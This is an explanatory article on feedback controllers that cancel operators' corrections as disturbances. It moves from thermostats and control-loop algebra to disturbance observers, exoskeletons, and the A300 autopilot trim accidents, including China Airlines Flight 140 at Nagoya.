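# Feedback controllers that treat human intervention as a disturbance to reject

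## How a feedback controller works and how a person can intervene in it

A feedback controller, or regulator, measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Room thermostats, cruise control in cars and aircraft autopilots all work this way. They are useful because they oppose whatever pushes the quantity off its target, such as cold weather, a hill or a gust of wind. When a person adjusts a machine that a controller is running, the controller may oppose the adjustment in the same way. Aircraft designers have repeatedly had to deal with this problem, because a pilot and an automatic system can both move the same tail surfaces.

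When someone in a chilly office plugs in a portable heater, the central heating may turn itself down. Bemidji State University's *Space Heater Information* (2022) explains that the thermostat senses the rise in temperature and shuts off the heat to that room and every other room it controls. People in the other rooms get cold and plug in their own heaters, which disrupts the heating further. The University of Maryland, Baltimore similarly warns that a heater near a thermostat leaves colleagues at the far end of the space colder than before. In both cases the thermostat is working correctly, because it is holding the temperature that somebody set.

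### The parts of the loop

The temperature at the thermostat is the controlled variable, the quantity that the controller measures and regulates. The number on the dial is the set point, or reference, which is the target value. The error is the set point minus the measured value, so a room at 65°F with the dial at 68°F has an error of 3 degrees. The furnace is the actuator, the device the controller uses to change the controlled variable.

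Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, illustrates these parts with a thermostat and gas furnace. It is 50°F outdoors, and at 6 a.m. the dial goes from 55°F to 65°F. This makes the error large, so the thermostat opens the gas valve and the furnace burns until the room is slightly above 65°F. The thermostat then cuts the gas, the room cools to slightly below the set point, and the cycle repeats.

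Heat leaks out through the walls of a house, faster when the wind blows or someone opens a door. Each of these is a disturbance, meaning any influence on the controlled variable that the controller did not command and does not take as an instruction. Disturbance rejection means opposing such influences so that the controlled variable stays near its set point. How much a controller can oppose depends on its authority. Authority, for a controller or a person, is how far and how strongly they can move the system. A furnace must be able to produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year, or the room will fall below the set point whatever the thermostat commands. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, describes this limit as the *range of the disturbance variable* (2013), the span within which a disturbance can vary without harming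 the working of the control system.

A thermostat measures the temperature at one spot on one wall, and the temperature in the rest of the house may be different. One textbook author put new ovens against the wall behind the thermostat, and now the study gets cold when dinner is baking on a cold day, unless somebody resets the dial. The same chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep "that reading" below 300°. The supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch grew dangerously hot. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, stated the general rule that control systems control what they sense. Their effect on everything else is a by-product, and it serves the user only if the sensor measures what the user cares about.

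### Four ways to intervene

An intervention is anything a person does to a running control loop, whatever the purpose. Engineers and pilots often have something narrower in mind. A correction is an intervention meant to change what the controller does or aims at, and an override is one meant to prevail over the controller's command. Whatever the purpose, the action can reach the loop in four ways:

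- The person changes the set point.
- The person acts on the controlled system alongside the controller, which keeps running.
- The person replaces the controller's output and drives the actuator directly.
- The person switches the controller off.

Suppose a thermostat is set to 68°F and an occupant wants the room at 72°F. Turning the dial to 72°F creates an error of 4 degrees, and the furnace supplies heat until the error is gone. The thermostat then holds the new temperature against changes in the weather, just as it held the old one. Powers points out that engineers give artificial controllers an adjustable reference because people will operate them. Turning the dial may still not be enough, because the furnace may be too weak to reach 72°F or a second controller may interfere. Tower Hamlets Council's *Room Thermostat*, advice for residents of a London borough, covers rooms that have both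 a wall thermostat and a thermostat on the radiator. The room never gets warmer than the lower of the two settings, and the boiler may fire continually if the radiator thermostat keeps the room below the wall thermostat's setting.

The portable heater acts alongside the controller and barely changes the temperature if it is near the thermostat. Suppose that holding 68°F on a cold day takes 5 kilowatts of heat, and that the occupant plugs in a 1.3-kilowatt heater, about the largest that Bemidji State University recommends. The furnace now has to average only 3.7 kilowatts, so the thermostat runs it for less of each hour and the temperature stays at 68°F. Some controllers also have integral action, a control output that keeps growing as long as any error remains. In a stable loop with enough control authority, integral action cancels a constant disturbance completely, as Texas A&M University's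 *Characteristics of Feedback Control Systems IV* proves.

The heater can raise the temperature in other conditions. Placed in a study far from the thermostat, it warms that room, and the furnace runs much as before because little of the extra heat reaches the sensor. On a mild day, when the house loses only 1 kilowatt at 68°F, the same heater takes even the thermostat's own room above the set point, because the thermostat can do nothing more to offset the heater once it has turned the furnace off. Controllers in the buildings at the University of Maryland, Baltimore can also cool a room. The air handlers there cool incoming air to 55°F and a coil then reheats it, so cutting the reheat sends cold air into the room.

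An occupant who bypasses the thermostat and holds the gas valve open has replaced the controller's output with their own, which is called manual control. The furnace burns, the room passes 68°F, and the thermostat's measurements no longer affect the furnace. Murrill's *Fundamentals of Process Control Theory* describes the industrial version, in which an operator reads an indicator, adjusts a flow by hand and remembers the set point. The occupant can keep the room at 72°F for as long as they watch the thermometer, but they also have to notice every draught and change in the weather, as the thermostat did. If they fall asleep with the valve open, the room keeps heating.

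Switching the controller off ends its opposition to the portable heater, but also cuts off the furnace's heat. The portable heater supplies only 1.3 kilowatts while the room loses 5, so the room ends up well below 68°F. Disengagement means that the controller stops acting, which does not by itself give the person the result they wanted. Much of the result depends on the state in which the controller leaves the actuator. A gas valve closes when the thermostat stops calling for heat. A motor that drives a heavy screw usually leaves the screw where it last stood, so a person who switches off the motor still has to undo what it did.

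### What makes something a disturbance

The occupant wanted the same four degrees at the dial and at the heater, but the two actions entered the loop at different points. In *Control with an Eye for Perception*, a tutorial on how people control machines, Flach treats intention and disturbance as qualitatively different inputs. A good controller keeps the output matched to the intention and unaffected by the disturbance. Flach adds that the literature often obscures the distinction by calling both "input".

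Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had already described the same arrangement, with a target-setter C and a disturbance D. If the regulator between them is perfect, the outcome takes whatever value C chooses, regardless of D, so Ashby concluded that perfect regulation gives C complete control over the outcome. In the room, the same regulation that makes the temperature follow the dial also cancels the effect of the occupant's heater. A thermostat with a single temperature sensor cannot distinguish warmth from the heater from warmth from a sunny window, so it could not let the heater change the room's temperature without letting the sun change it too.

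In Powers's equations, the measured quantity is the sum of two contributions, one from the controller's own output and one from everything else, which Powers groups into a single "disturbing quantity". A Danfoss thermostat manual lists electric fires, televisions, wall lamps and table lamps as things that may interfere with the device if they are too close. The sensor receives heat from both the electric fire and the television, though someone turned on the first for warmth and the second to watch it. Gao (2014), in *On the centrality of disturbance rejection in automatic control*, likewise writes that the principle of the flyball governor, the spinning-weight device that regulated the speed of steam engines, "basically ignores the cause but acts on the effect".

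"Disturbance" therefore names an influence's role in the loop's design, regardless of where the influence comes from or whether anyone intended it. Official definitions can give the opposite impression. Electropedia's *disturbance variable* (2013) is an "undesired, independent and mostly unpredictable" input from outside the system, and NIST's *Disturbance*, which takes its wording from a 1979 instrumentation standard, also begins with "undesired". But the occupant wants the warmth. It is undesired only from the standpoint of whoever specified the loop, who wanted one temperature held and counted every other influence on it as unwanted. "Independent" also fits poorly. The people down the corridor at Bemidji plug in their heaters because the thermostat has cut their heat, so the heat they add depends on what the controller does.

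Designers can also move the boundary between disturbance and system. In Gao's example of a robot arm, the force that one joint exerts on the next is external to the second joint but internal to the robot. Ashby defined D only by its function, as "that which disturbs", and advised redrawing the boundary where the first attempt did not fit. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list the number of people in the house among a thermostat's disturbances, along with opening doors and changes in the outside temperature. Pearson describes newer thermostats that use a motion detector to tell whether anybody is home and learn a temperature schedule from the pattern. Such a thermostat offsets a resident's body heat and changes its set point in response to their movement, and the resident may have intended neither.

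### The tail of an aircraft

In an aircraft the controlled variable is often pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. Pilots control it mainly from the tail, which has a large horizontal stabilizer with a smaller surface, the elevator, hinged to its rear edge. FAA's *Flight Controls*, a chapter from the US aviation regulator, explains that pulling the control column back tilts the elevator up, which forces the tail down and the nose up. Pilots use trim to avoid holding such a force continuously. Most jet transports trim by pivoting the whole stabilizer on a jackscrew, which a motor drives on larger aircraft. *B737 controlability* (FCeng84, 2019) describes this layout on the Boeing 737, where the moving stabilizer carries the elevators with it. MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, moves the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets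 the oncoming air, is high. If that angle grows too large, the airflow separates from the wing and the wing stalls. MCAS thus works through the trim surface, which is large enough to overpower the elevator. D. P. Davies's *Handling the Big Jets*, quoted by a contributor to the pilots' forum thread *Pitch Authority*, notes that the tail's area is much larger than the elevator's, so a smaller movement of the tail produces the same balancing force. A correctly positioned stabilizer therefore leaves the elevator's full travel free for manoeuvring, but if the stabilizer is set against what the pilot needs, the elevator may not have enough authority left. *Pitch Authority* (Scott, 2010) gives the example of a go-around, an abandoned landing, from approach speed with the flaps fully extended. The added thrust pitches the nose up, and the pilot has to push hard on the column while retrimming the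 stabilizer.

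## Why a control loop cancels an operator's push

A pilot's column and a trim motor both act on the tail, just as a portable heater and a furnace both warm a room. If the controller keeps running while the person pushes, how much of the push's effect remains depends on how strongly the controller responds to an error.

### The cancellation formula

In the standard diagram of a feedback loop, the push enters beside the controller's output, so that both act on the controlled system together. *Controller Design*, a chapter from a textbook on industrial controllers, analyses this arrangement. Six symbols describe it, and each quantity counts as a change from a steady starting state:

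- y is the controlled variable, such as the temperature of a room.
- r is the set point.
- u is the controller's output, such as the heat from a furnace.
- d is the push, in the same units as u.
- P stands for the plant, the engineers' word for the controlled system. It is the factor that turns an input into a change in y.
- C stands for the controller. It is the factor that turns an error into a controller output.

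The plant responds to the sum of the two inputs, so y = P(u + d). The controller responds to the error, so u = C(r − y). Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = PC(r − y) + Pd. Collecting the y terms and dividing by 1 + PC then gives:

y = [PC/(1 + PC)] r + [P/(1 + PC)] d

With no controller, C is zero and the push changes y by Pd. A running controller divides that change by 1 + PC. Its output changes by −[PC/(1 + PC)] d, so it acts against the push. If PC is 99, the controller offsets 99% of the push and 1% remains. The same high gain brings the first term close to r, so a loop that cancels pushes well also follows its set point closely.

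P and C are plain numbers here, which is enough once the loop has settled. To describe changes over time, engineers replace them with transfer functions, which give the factor for each input frequency, and the algebra stays the same. *Disturbance Rejection*, a University of Illinois lecture slide, applies this algebra to an electric motor with a load torque on its shaft. The controller divides the load's effect on the speed by one plus the loop gain.

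A designer can adjust the response to the set point separately from the response to a push. *Controller Design* adds a block F that acts on the set point before it reaches the controller. F multiplies only the first term of the formula, so a machine can follow its dial slowly and gently while opposing a push as hard as before. An operator therefore cannot predict a machine's response to a push from its response to the dial.

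The gain has to be limited because feedback also amplifies sensor noise, and a delay can make the loop unstable. According to the chapter, when a process has a delay, the crossover frequency in radians per second must be less than one divided by that delay. The crossover frequency is roughly the highest frequency at which the loop still acts strongly. With a delay of 2 seconds, the loop can strongly oppose only pushes that take longer than about 12 seconds per cycle. The controller therefore resists a steady lean almost as strongly as it can, but offers little resistance to someone rocking the machine once a second.

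### A room held at 20 °C

Suppose it is 10 °C outdoors and a room is at its set point of 20 °C. A controller varies the furnace's output smoothly, unlike the on-off thermostats described earlier. If each unit of heat warms the room by 1 °C once the temperature has settled, P is 1 and the furnace is supplying 10 units. Someone then switches on a portable heater that supplies 5 units. If the furnace kept supplying 10 units, the room would reach 25 °C.

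A proportional controller changes its output in proportion to the error. With a gain of 4, the formula gives a rise of 5/(1 + 4) = 1 °C, so the room settles at 21 °C. The error is then −1 °C and the controller has cut the furnace by 4 units, which leaves 1 of the heater's 5 units to warm the room. A gain of 9 would leave a rise of 0.5 °C, and a gain of 49 would leave 0.1 °C. Some of the push always remains because the controller would return the furnace to 10 units if the error disappeared.

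Integral action removes the remainder. Suppose the controller instead changes the furnace output by 0.5 units per minute for each degree of error. When the heater warms the room above 20 °C, the controller keeps turning the furnace down until the room is back at 20 °C. By then it has cut the furnace output by exactly 5 units. An integrator has unlimited gain for a constant error, so P/(1 + PC) falls to zero.

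This works even if the designer does not know the size of the heater. The proof from Texas A&M University also allows for changes in the plant and controller, such as a window that lets out more heat than expected, as long as the integrator stays accurate and the loop stays stable. Stability can be hard to achieve, and the lecture includes a plant that no controller with only proportional and integral terms can stabilize. But complete cancellation is still possible with some unstable plants, as a slide on *Proportional-Integral-Derivative (PID) Control* shows for a system that would run away from its set point without control.

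When the person switches the heater off, the furnace is supplying 5 units to a room that needs 10, so the room turns cold, and this is the main effect the person feels from having used the heater. If the room's temperature responded instantly, it would drop to 15 °C, then recover to about 18.2 °C after two minutes and 19.6 °C after five as the controller restored the furnace's output. A real room stores heat in its walls and furniture, so it cools more slowly and not as far.

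### When the person keeps adjusting

People rarely push once and stop. Suppose the occupant wants 24 °C and, whenever the room is colder, turns the heater up by 0.5 units per minute for each degree of shortfall. The occupant is now an integrating controller too, as fast as the automatic one but with a different target.

The temperature can hold steady only if the occupant adds heat as fast as the controller removes it. If both respond equally strongly to the same error, this happens midway between their targets, at 22 °C. The room is then 2 degrees too cold for the occupant, who adds 1 unit of heat each minute, and 2 degrees too warm for the controller, which removes 1 unit each minute. The temperature holds steady while the two outputs keep moving further apart, until one reaches a limit.

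The furnace started at 10 units and cannot go below zero, so in a room that responds instantly it can keep this up for about 11 minutes. What happens next depends on the largest output of the portable heater:

| Heater's largest output | Which reaches its limit first | Final room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | The heater, after about 4 minutes | 20 °C |
| 11 units | The heater, after about 10 minutes | 21 °C |
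| 14 units or more | The furnace, after about 11 minutes | 24 °C |

With the small heater, the occupant can't add enough heat, and the controller brings the room back to its set point. With the large one, the controller can't cut the furnace's heat any further, and the occupant gets 24 °C. In the middle row both end at their limits, with the heater full on and the furnace off. The side with more authority determines the final temperature. If the controller integrated three times as fast, the room would pause at 21 °C instead of 22 °C and the outputs would drift faster, but the final temperatures would be the same.

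Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad, in *Split parallel control*, simulated the same conflict between two automatic controllers. The first had a set point of 50 and the second 52, and the process stayed at 51 while the first controller's output fell and the second's rose. At about time 80 the first controller's output reached 0%, and the second then brought the process to 52. Plant engineers call this conflict "fighting". It happens because infinitely many pairs of outputs give the same process value, so that value doesn't determine how much each controller contributes. The paper also shows algebraically that the outputs drift faster when the set points are further apart.

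Industry uses this behaviour deliberately. In one of the paper's examples, a house has cheap hot-water heating with a set point of 23 °C and expensive electric heating with a set point of 22 °C. On a mild day, the hot water holds 23 °C and the electric heating stays off. On a very cold day, the hot water reaches its 100% limit, the temperature falls towards 22 °C and the electric heating starts. The designer chose the set points and limits so that the electric heating runs only when the hot water can't supply enough heat. An occupant's portable heater competes with the heating system in the same way, but nobody has chosen which of the two will reach its limit.

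An operator and a controller can also make each other unstable. Forsman and colleagues tuned two identical simulated controllers so aggressively that raising either one's gain by about a third would have made its loop unstable. With set points of 50 and 51, the pair kept oscillating, because two controllers that push the same way at the same time double the gain. They recommend tuning each loop to stay stable even if its gain doubles. A person who corrects as sharply as the controller could use up the same stability margin, although people respond less regularly than the simulated controllers did.

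Two integrators can conflict even when they share a target. *Interaction*, another textbook chapter, simulates two motors that drive one shaft, each with its own integrating controller and the same set point. After a brief measurement error in one controller, the shaft returned to the right speed, but one motor was carrying much more of the load and the other was braking. The chapter's remedy is to keep a single integrator and divide its output between the motors. *Noise-Induced Limitations to the Scalability of Distributed Integral Control* (2018) describes another remedy for networks of controllers, in which they exchange their accumulated outputs and bring them into agreement. The occupant and the furnace have no such link unless a designer adds one.

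### The internal model principle

The integral controller cancelled the heater's effect completely while the heater's output was constant. When the occupant raised the output by 1 unit every minute, the controller left the room 2 °C too warm, because it needs an error of 2 °C to cut the furnace by 1 unit a minute. The internal model principle, described in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, explains the difference. It says roughly that a system that cancels every disturbance in a class must contain a part that can generate those disturbances itself.

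An integrator holds its last value when the error at its input is zero, so it can supply whatever constant output cancels a constant push. Cancelling a push that grows steadily requires two integrators in series, and cancelling a rhythmic push requires an oscillator at the same frequency. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) states that, in systems with several inputs and outputs, the controller must contain all the unstable dynamics of whatever generates the signals. These are the components that do not die away, such as a constant or a steady oscillation.

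With a second integrator and suitable tuning, the thermostat would bring the room back to 20 °C even while the occupant kept turning the heater up. The occupant would be 4 degrees short of the temperature they want, so they would add 2 units a minute instead of 1 and reach the heater's limit sooner. The better internal model would make the controller counteract the occupant more strongly without giving it any more information about what the occupant wants.

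The word "model" can suggest more than the theorems prove. An integrator models a constant disturbance, and it cancels one equally well whether the source is a heater, a patch of sun or a thermometer somebody has moved. *Noise equals control* (2025) explains that the controller has access to only some of the system's variables and has to reconstruct the disturbance from those. It reconstructs how the disturbance varies over time, which is all it needs to cancel it.

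The internal model principle covers a family of results with different conditions. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version, for linear systems, in the mid-1970s. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) sets out a typical formulation, in which the disturbances come from an environment that the plant and controller cannot affect. Wonham called this environment a "convenient fiction", a placeholder for the disturbances that the controller has to offset. It fits the weather well, but not an occupant who turns up the heater because the furnace has cut back. A persistent operator is easier to analyse as a second controller.

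### Disturbance observers and "total disturbance"

A controller that uses only the error can respond only after the push has moved the controlled variable. According to Tian and Gao's *From Poncelet's Invariance Principle to Active Disturbance Rejection*, the French engineer Jean-Victor Poncelet proposed a faster method for steam engines in 1829. The disturbance itself would produce the signal that cancelled its effect. As Gao describes it, Poncelet's governor measured the load on the engine and moved the steam valve immediately, ideally before the speed changed. The method requires measuring the disturbance, which most machines cannot do.

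A disturbance observer estimates the disturbance instead. It is a calculation that runs inside the controller, in three steps:

1. It uses a simple model of the plant to predict how the controlled variable should respond to the controller's own output.
2. It compares the prediction with the measurement and works out what extra input would explain the difference.
3. It filters out some of the noise and subtracts the estimated input from the controller's next command.

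The model predicts that the room will stay at 20 °C when the furnace supplies 10 units of heat. If the temperature starts to climb, the observer can estimate from the rate of warming that about 5 extra units are coming in. The controller then cuts the furnace by 5 units, long before the room could reach 25 °C.

*Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control and Its Applications* (Sariyildiz, Oboe and Ohnishi, 2019) dates the disturbance observer to Ohnishi's 1983 work on motors. In 1987 Ohnishi extended it by treating the sum of external forces and everything the plant model left out as one fictitious disturbance. This made it possible to control a robot arm using a simple linear model, even though the arm's real dynamics are complicated. Manufacturers now build such observers into commercial motor drives.

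Jingqing Han, a Chinese control theorist, took the same step in a more general form in 1995. His method, active disturbance rejection control, treats the combined effect of unknown internal dynamics and external forces as one extra variable and estimates it continuously. Tian and Gao call this variable the "total disturbance". If u₀ is the command that would suit an undisturbed plant and f̂ is the estimate, the controller sends u₀ − f̂. Gao later defined disturbance as the difference between what a system is and what it should be, and argued that it would have no effect in an ideal control system.

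The total disturbance on a robot's joint includes friction, error in the arm's assumed weight, the pull of a cable and the force of a person's hand. Several other methods also combine all unmodelled effects into one total. Hu, Camacho and Xie compare these methods in *Feedforward and Feedback Control of Dynamic Systems* and find that they differ mainly in how they define, estimate and offset the total. One of them, time delay control, assumes that the disturbance is about the same as it was a moment ago.

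Active rejection is less of a break with ordinary feedback, which Tian and Gao call passive, than they suggest. Sariyildiz and colleagues point out that an observer that works from measurements implicitly creates a feedback loop. Observers also usually treat the disturbance as constant, as an integrator does, so they lag when it changes. If a heater's output rises by 1 unit a minute, a simple observer with a gain of 5 per minute underestimates it by 0.2 units. Raising the gain reduces the lag but lets in more sensor noise. Beyond a certain point, suppressing slow disturbances more strongly also makes the loop more sensitive to disturbances at middle frequencies.

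Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Extended Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers for Exoskeletons*, applied the method to a powered frame that moves with a person's legs. They count the wearer's "active intention" among the disturbances, and their controller subtracts the estimated disturbance from the motor command. In the experiments, they fixed the frame at the waist and attached weights to stand in for a patient's leg. In the slowest test, the average error in the hip angle was 1.66 thousandths of a radian without an observer and 0.31 with the best one. In another test, a person pushed the moving shank by hand, and the two new observers tracked the push faster than the conventional one did. Faster tracking lets the motors oppose the hand sooner, which helps when guiding a leg along a prescribed path, but a patient trying to stop the movement would meet the same opposition.

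The same technique can make a machine yield to its operator. *Neuromechanical model-based adaptive control of bi-lateral ankle exoskeletons* (2021) describes a device that controls the torque between the wearer's leg and the frame. Its observer also treats the wearer's voluntary movement as a disturbance. But to hold the torque constant while the ankle moves, the controller has to move the frame with the ankle, so the wearer feels little resistance. Both exoskeletons reject the wearer's movement as a disturbance, and the choice of controlled variable determines whether the wearer feels opposition or help.

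### Telling a hand from a gust

Like the single-sensor thermostat, an observer with one measurement can estimate only the sum of all the influences. Making the observer more accurate improves that estimate but doesn't separate the influences. O'Reilly's *Common Feedback Architectures*, a chapter on feedback control for computer systems, notes that the usual diagram models a load disturbance as not directly observable. The controller needs information from outside that diagram to separate a person's contribution from the rest.

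A controller can detect a person's action most directly with a sensor where the person acts, such as a force sensor in a control column or a power meter at a heater's socket. A heating controller can also measure outdoor temperature and sunlight, subtract their effects, and attribute the remainder to people, although the remainder also includes any error in its model of the room. Robot designers do something similar when they use a disturbance observer as a force sensor, an application that Sariyildiz and colleagues trace to Murakami. The observer's estimate can show that something is pressing on the arm, but that could be a wall rather than a person.

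The timing of a push may not reliably distinguish a hand from a gust. Li and colleagues describe a wearer's intention as personal and loosely structured, which makes it hard for a learning method to capture. They also list both friction and human intention as fast-varying disturbances, so a filter that separated fast disturbances from slow ones would group friction and intention together.

Detecting a person's push does not determine how the controller should respond. Poncelet's governor measured the load to oppose it sooner, and a controller could use a force sensor in a pilot's column the same way. In the room, a meter reading of 5 units from the heater could trigger an immediate 5-unit cut in the furnace, or it could raise the set point from 20 °C to 25 °C. The designer has to supply a rule that treats the measured push as an instruction, and the rule must also identify what the person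 wants. The occupant may want 25 °C, or 22 °C, or only to dry some laundry. Robots that interpret a push therefore need a model of how people's forces relate to their goals.

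## Autopilots that trimmed against their pilots

With some autopilots, pushing on the control column neither changed the autopilot's target nor disconnected it. The autopilot treated the push as a disturbance and moved the stabilizer to cancel it. This happened on 26 April 1994 on China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

### How automatic trim works

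An autopilot controls pitch through two tail surfaces, the elevator and the stabilizer. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004), which concerns another A300-600, explains that the autopilot deflects the elevator to correct the altitude, and the trim system adjusts the stabilizer after a short delay. Once the stabilizer supplies the force, the elevator can return towards the middle of its travel, so the pilot does not feel a heavy control column when the autopilot disconnects.

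Automatic trim resembles integral action, because the stabilizer keeps moving as long as a load remains on the elevator. The load usually comes from a change in speed, thrust or weight, and trimming removes it, but trimming can't remove a load that comes from the pilot pushing on the column. Suppose an autopilot is holding an altitude and the pilot pushes the column forward to descend. The aircraft drops below its target altitude, so the autopilot commands nose-up. Because the pilot is holding the elevator down, the command takes effect through the stabilizer. As the nose comes up, the pilot pushes harder, and the stabilizer keeps moving.

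The stabilizer and elevator can move far apart while the flight path hardly changes. Disconnecting the autopilot stops the stabilizer but does not return it to its earlier position. The pilot must then use the elevator to offset the stabilizer's full displacement until someone retrims it.

### Flight 140

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), Japan's final report on the accident, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The first officer was flying by hand down the glide slope, the radio beam that marks the descent to the runway, and at about 1,070 feet accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects an automatic go-around. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the direction the fingers close, so a hand adjusting the thrust can trigger it.

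| Seconds after the go lever | Event | Stabilizer, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thrust starts to rise | 5.3° | 0° to 1° |
| 13 | Both autopilots engage | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| about 32 | Stabilizer stops at full nose-up | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 44 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | 12.3° | about 9° |
| 52 | Automatic stall protection adds thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° |
| 58 | Captain takes over | 12.3° | near its limit |
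| 100 | Aircraft hits the ground | | |

The added thrust carried the aircraft above the glide slope, and it levelled off at about 1,040 feet. The captain told the first officer to "disengage it". Six seconds later somebody engaged both autopilots, and the investigators could not establish who. Because go-around mode was still selected, the autopilots were set to climb. The first officer was already pushing down to descend to the runway, and about five seconds after the autopilots engaged, the captain ordered him to push down.

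The first officer's push overpowered the autopilot's hold on the elevators, so the nose-up command acted only through the stabilizer. For a few seconds the elevators and stabilizer cancelled each other out and the aircraft flew level, then began to descend when the first officer reduced thrust. But the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and soon the nose rose despite the push. The first officer apparently pressed the electric trim switch three times to reduce the force on the control column, but the switch does nothing while the autopilot is engaged.

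The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The investigators think the crew only pressed the land mode button, which could not cancel go-around mode. The crew first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance.

When the first officer disconnected the autopilots, at about 700 feet, the stabilizer stayed at its nose-up limit. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." The aircraft slowed and its angle of attack grew until alpha floor, a stall protection function, increased the thrust. The engines hang below the wing, so the extra thrust pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the column to its forward limit, but the aircraft still climbed.

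The captain then gave up the landing and added thrust for a go-around, but trimmed nose-down only in short bursts, probably without knowing the stabilizer's position. The nose reached about 52° above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled and fell from about 1,700 feet.

Four months after the crash, the US accident investigator, NTSB (1994), had put the stabilizer at 5.27° before the movement and 12.8° after it. The starting angle matches the Japanese one once rounded, but the final angle differs by half a degree. The Japanese final angle is probably more accurate, because it comes from the full investigation, which also checked the recorded movement against a computer simulation. In both accounts, the stabilizer moved for about 18 seconds, at roughly 0.4° per second, until it reached full nose-up.

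Neither investigation found a fault in the flight controls. The simulation showed that the trim had worked as designed, so the case differs from a runaway, in which a failed motor or switch drives the stabilizer.

### What a push did in each mode

The A300-600 responded to a push on the column in three ways, depending on the autopilot's mode. The manual pages that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reprinted give these rules for an aircraft like the one at Nagoya:

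| Autopilot mode | Effect of pushing the column |
|---|---|
| Most modes, such as holding an altitude | Above about 15 kg (33 pounds) of force, the autopilot disconnected |
| Capturing the glide slope | The elevator moved in proportion to the force, and the autopilot resumed guidance when the pilot let go |
| Go-around, and the last part of an automatic landing | Above about 20 kg (44 pounds), the pilot overpowered the elevator, but the autopilot stayed engaged and trimmed the other way |

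The A300's autopilot responded differently to the same push on the control column depending on its mode. While the aircraft was capturing the glide slope, the push helped the autopilot. In most other modes, it overrode the autopilot and ended its control. In go-around mode, the autopilot treated the push as a disturbance. The investigators thought that experience of helping the autopilot onto the glide slope might have persuaded the crew that they could override it throughout an approach. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, and may have expected the A300 to yield as they did.

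The NTSB and the Japanese report describe the disconnection rule differently. According to the NTSB, a force of about 33 pounds disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but below that height no force would do so in land or go-around mode. The Japanese report has no 1,500-foot limit, and in its version a push could not disconnect go-around mode at any height. Flight 140 was in go-around mode at about 1,000 feet when the stabilizer began to move, so under either version the first officer could not have disconnected the autopilot by pushing, no matter how hard.

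### The Moscow upset and two earlier ones

Pilots had fought the same trim system at least three times before. In March 1985, the crew of an A300-600 kept pushing the control column to descend after the autopilot had begun to hold an altitude, evidently believing the autopilot was off, and the stabilizer ran to its nose-up stop. In January 1989, the captain of an older A300 accidentally triggered the go levers on approach to Helsinki and pushed against the resulting pull-up to spare the passengers discomfort. The nose later rose to 35.5° and the speed fell to 94 knots before the crew recovered by turning the trim wheel by hand.

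The most violent upset came on 11 February 1991, when air traffic control ordered an Airbus A310 of the German airline Interflug to go around on its approach to Moscow. The crew selected go-around mode with the autopilot engaged. The lightly loaded aircraft climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the control column forward to reduce the climb. His push moved the elevators to 14° nose-down, while the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer to 12° nose-up.

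At 1,503 feet the autopilot switched to the mode that captures a selected altitude. In that mode, the pilot's continued push disconnected the autopilot. This may explain the 1,500-foot limit in the American letter, which attributes the disconnection to the aircraft's height. The stabilizer stayed where it was and the engines stayed at high thrust. The nose rose to 88° and the speed fell to 30 knots.

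The aircraft stalled, dived and climbed again, higher each time, until the fourth climb peaked at 11,755 feet. (The NTSB counted three pitch-ups.) Throughout, the crew believed the autopilot was still engaged. They recovered by reducing thrust and unintentionally operating the electric trim. Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991* records 109 people on board, no deaths and only minor damage.

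### The 1993 service bulletin

After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed the 15 kg disconnection and introduced it in 1988 for most modes but not go-around. The aircraft that crashed at Nagoya was built with this feature. On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued service bulletin A300-22-6021, a notice to airlines describing a software change that would extend the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the 1993 change would have disconnected the autopilots on Flight 140 and kept the stabilizer from running to its limit.

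Below 400 feet the autopilot would still stay engaged. According to the NTSB, Airbus reasoned that a pilot so close to the runway would need only slight inputs, and that the forces in any struggle with the autopilot should not become very high before landing. The NTSB was not persuaded, because the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit. The Japanese investigators noted that a pilot who starts a go-around from very low altitude and pushes forward on the controls to limit the climb could still set the trim running.

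Airbus classed the bulletin as "Recommended", one step below "Mandatory". China Airlines received it on 29 July 1993, judged it not urgent, and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. The airline had sent eight computers for repair in 1992, but sent none between the bulletin and the accident. The repair shop in Singapore that could do the work did not begin such modifications until December 1993.

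The bulletin's wording made this delay easier to justify. It listed the disconnection under "operational benefits and/or passenger comfort", and Taiwan's representative complained that it did not mention safety. The aviation magazine Flight International reported a stronger Taiwanese claim, that Airbus had not notified its customers of the modification. The date China Airlines received the bulletin contradicts that claim, but the complaint about the wording is still valid. After the accident, the airline modified its whole fleet in about four months.

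### Design, crew and training

The final report lists twelve causal factors without ranking them. Several concern the crew, who engaged the autopilots in the wrong mode, kept pushing against a strong force and did not understand the override. The captain also took over late. Other factors concern the design, including the position of the go lever, the lack of a warning and the thrust that alpha floor added to an aircraft already trimmed nose-up.

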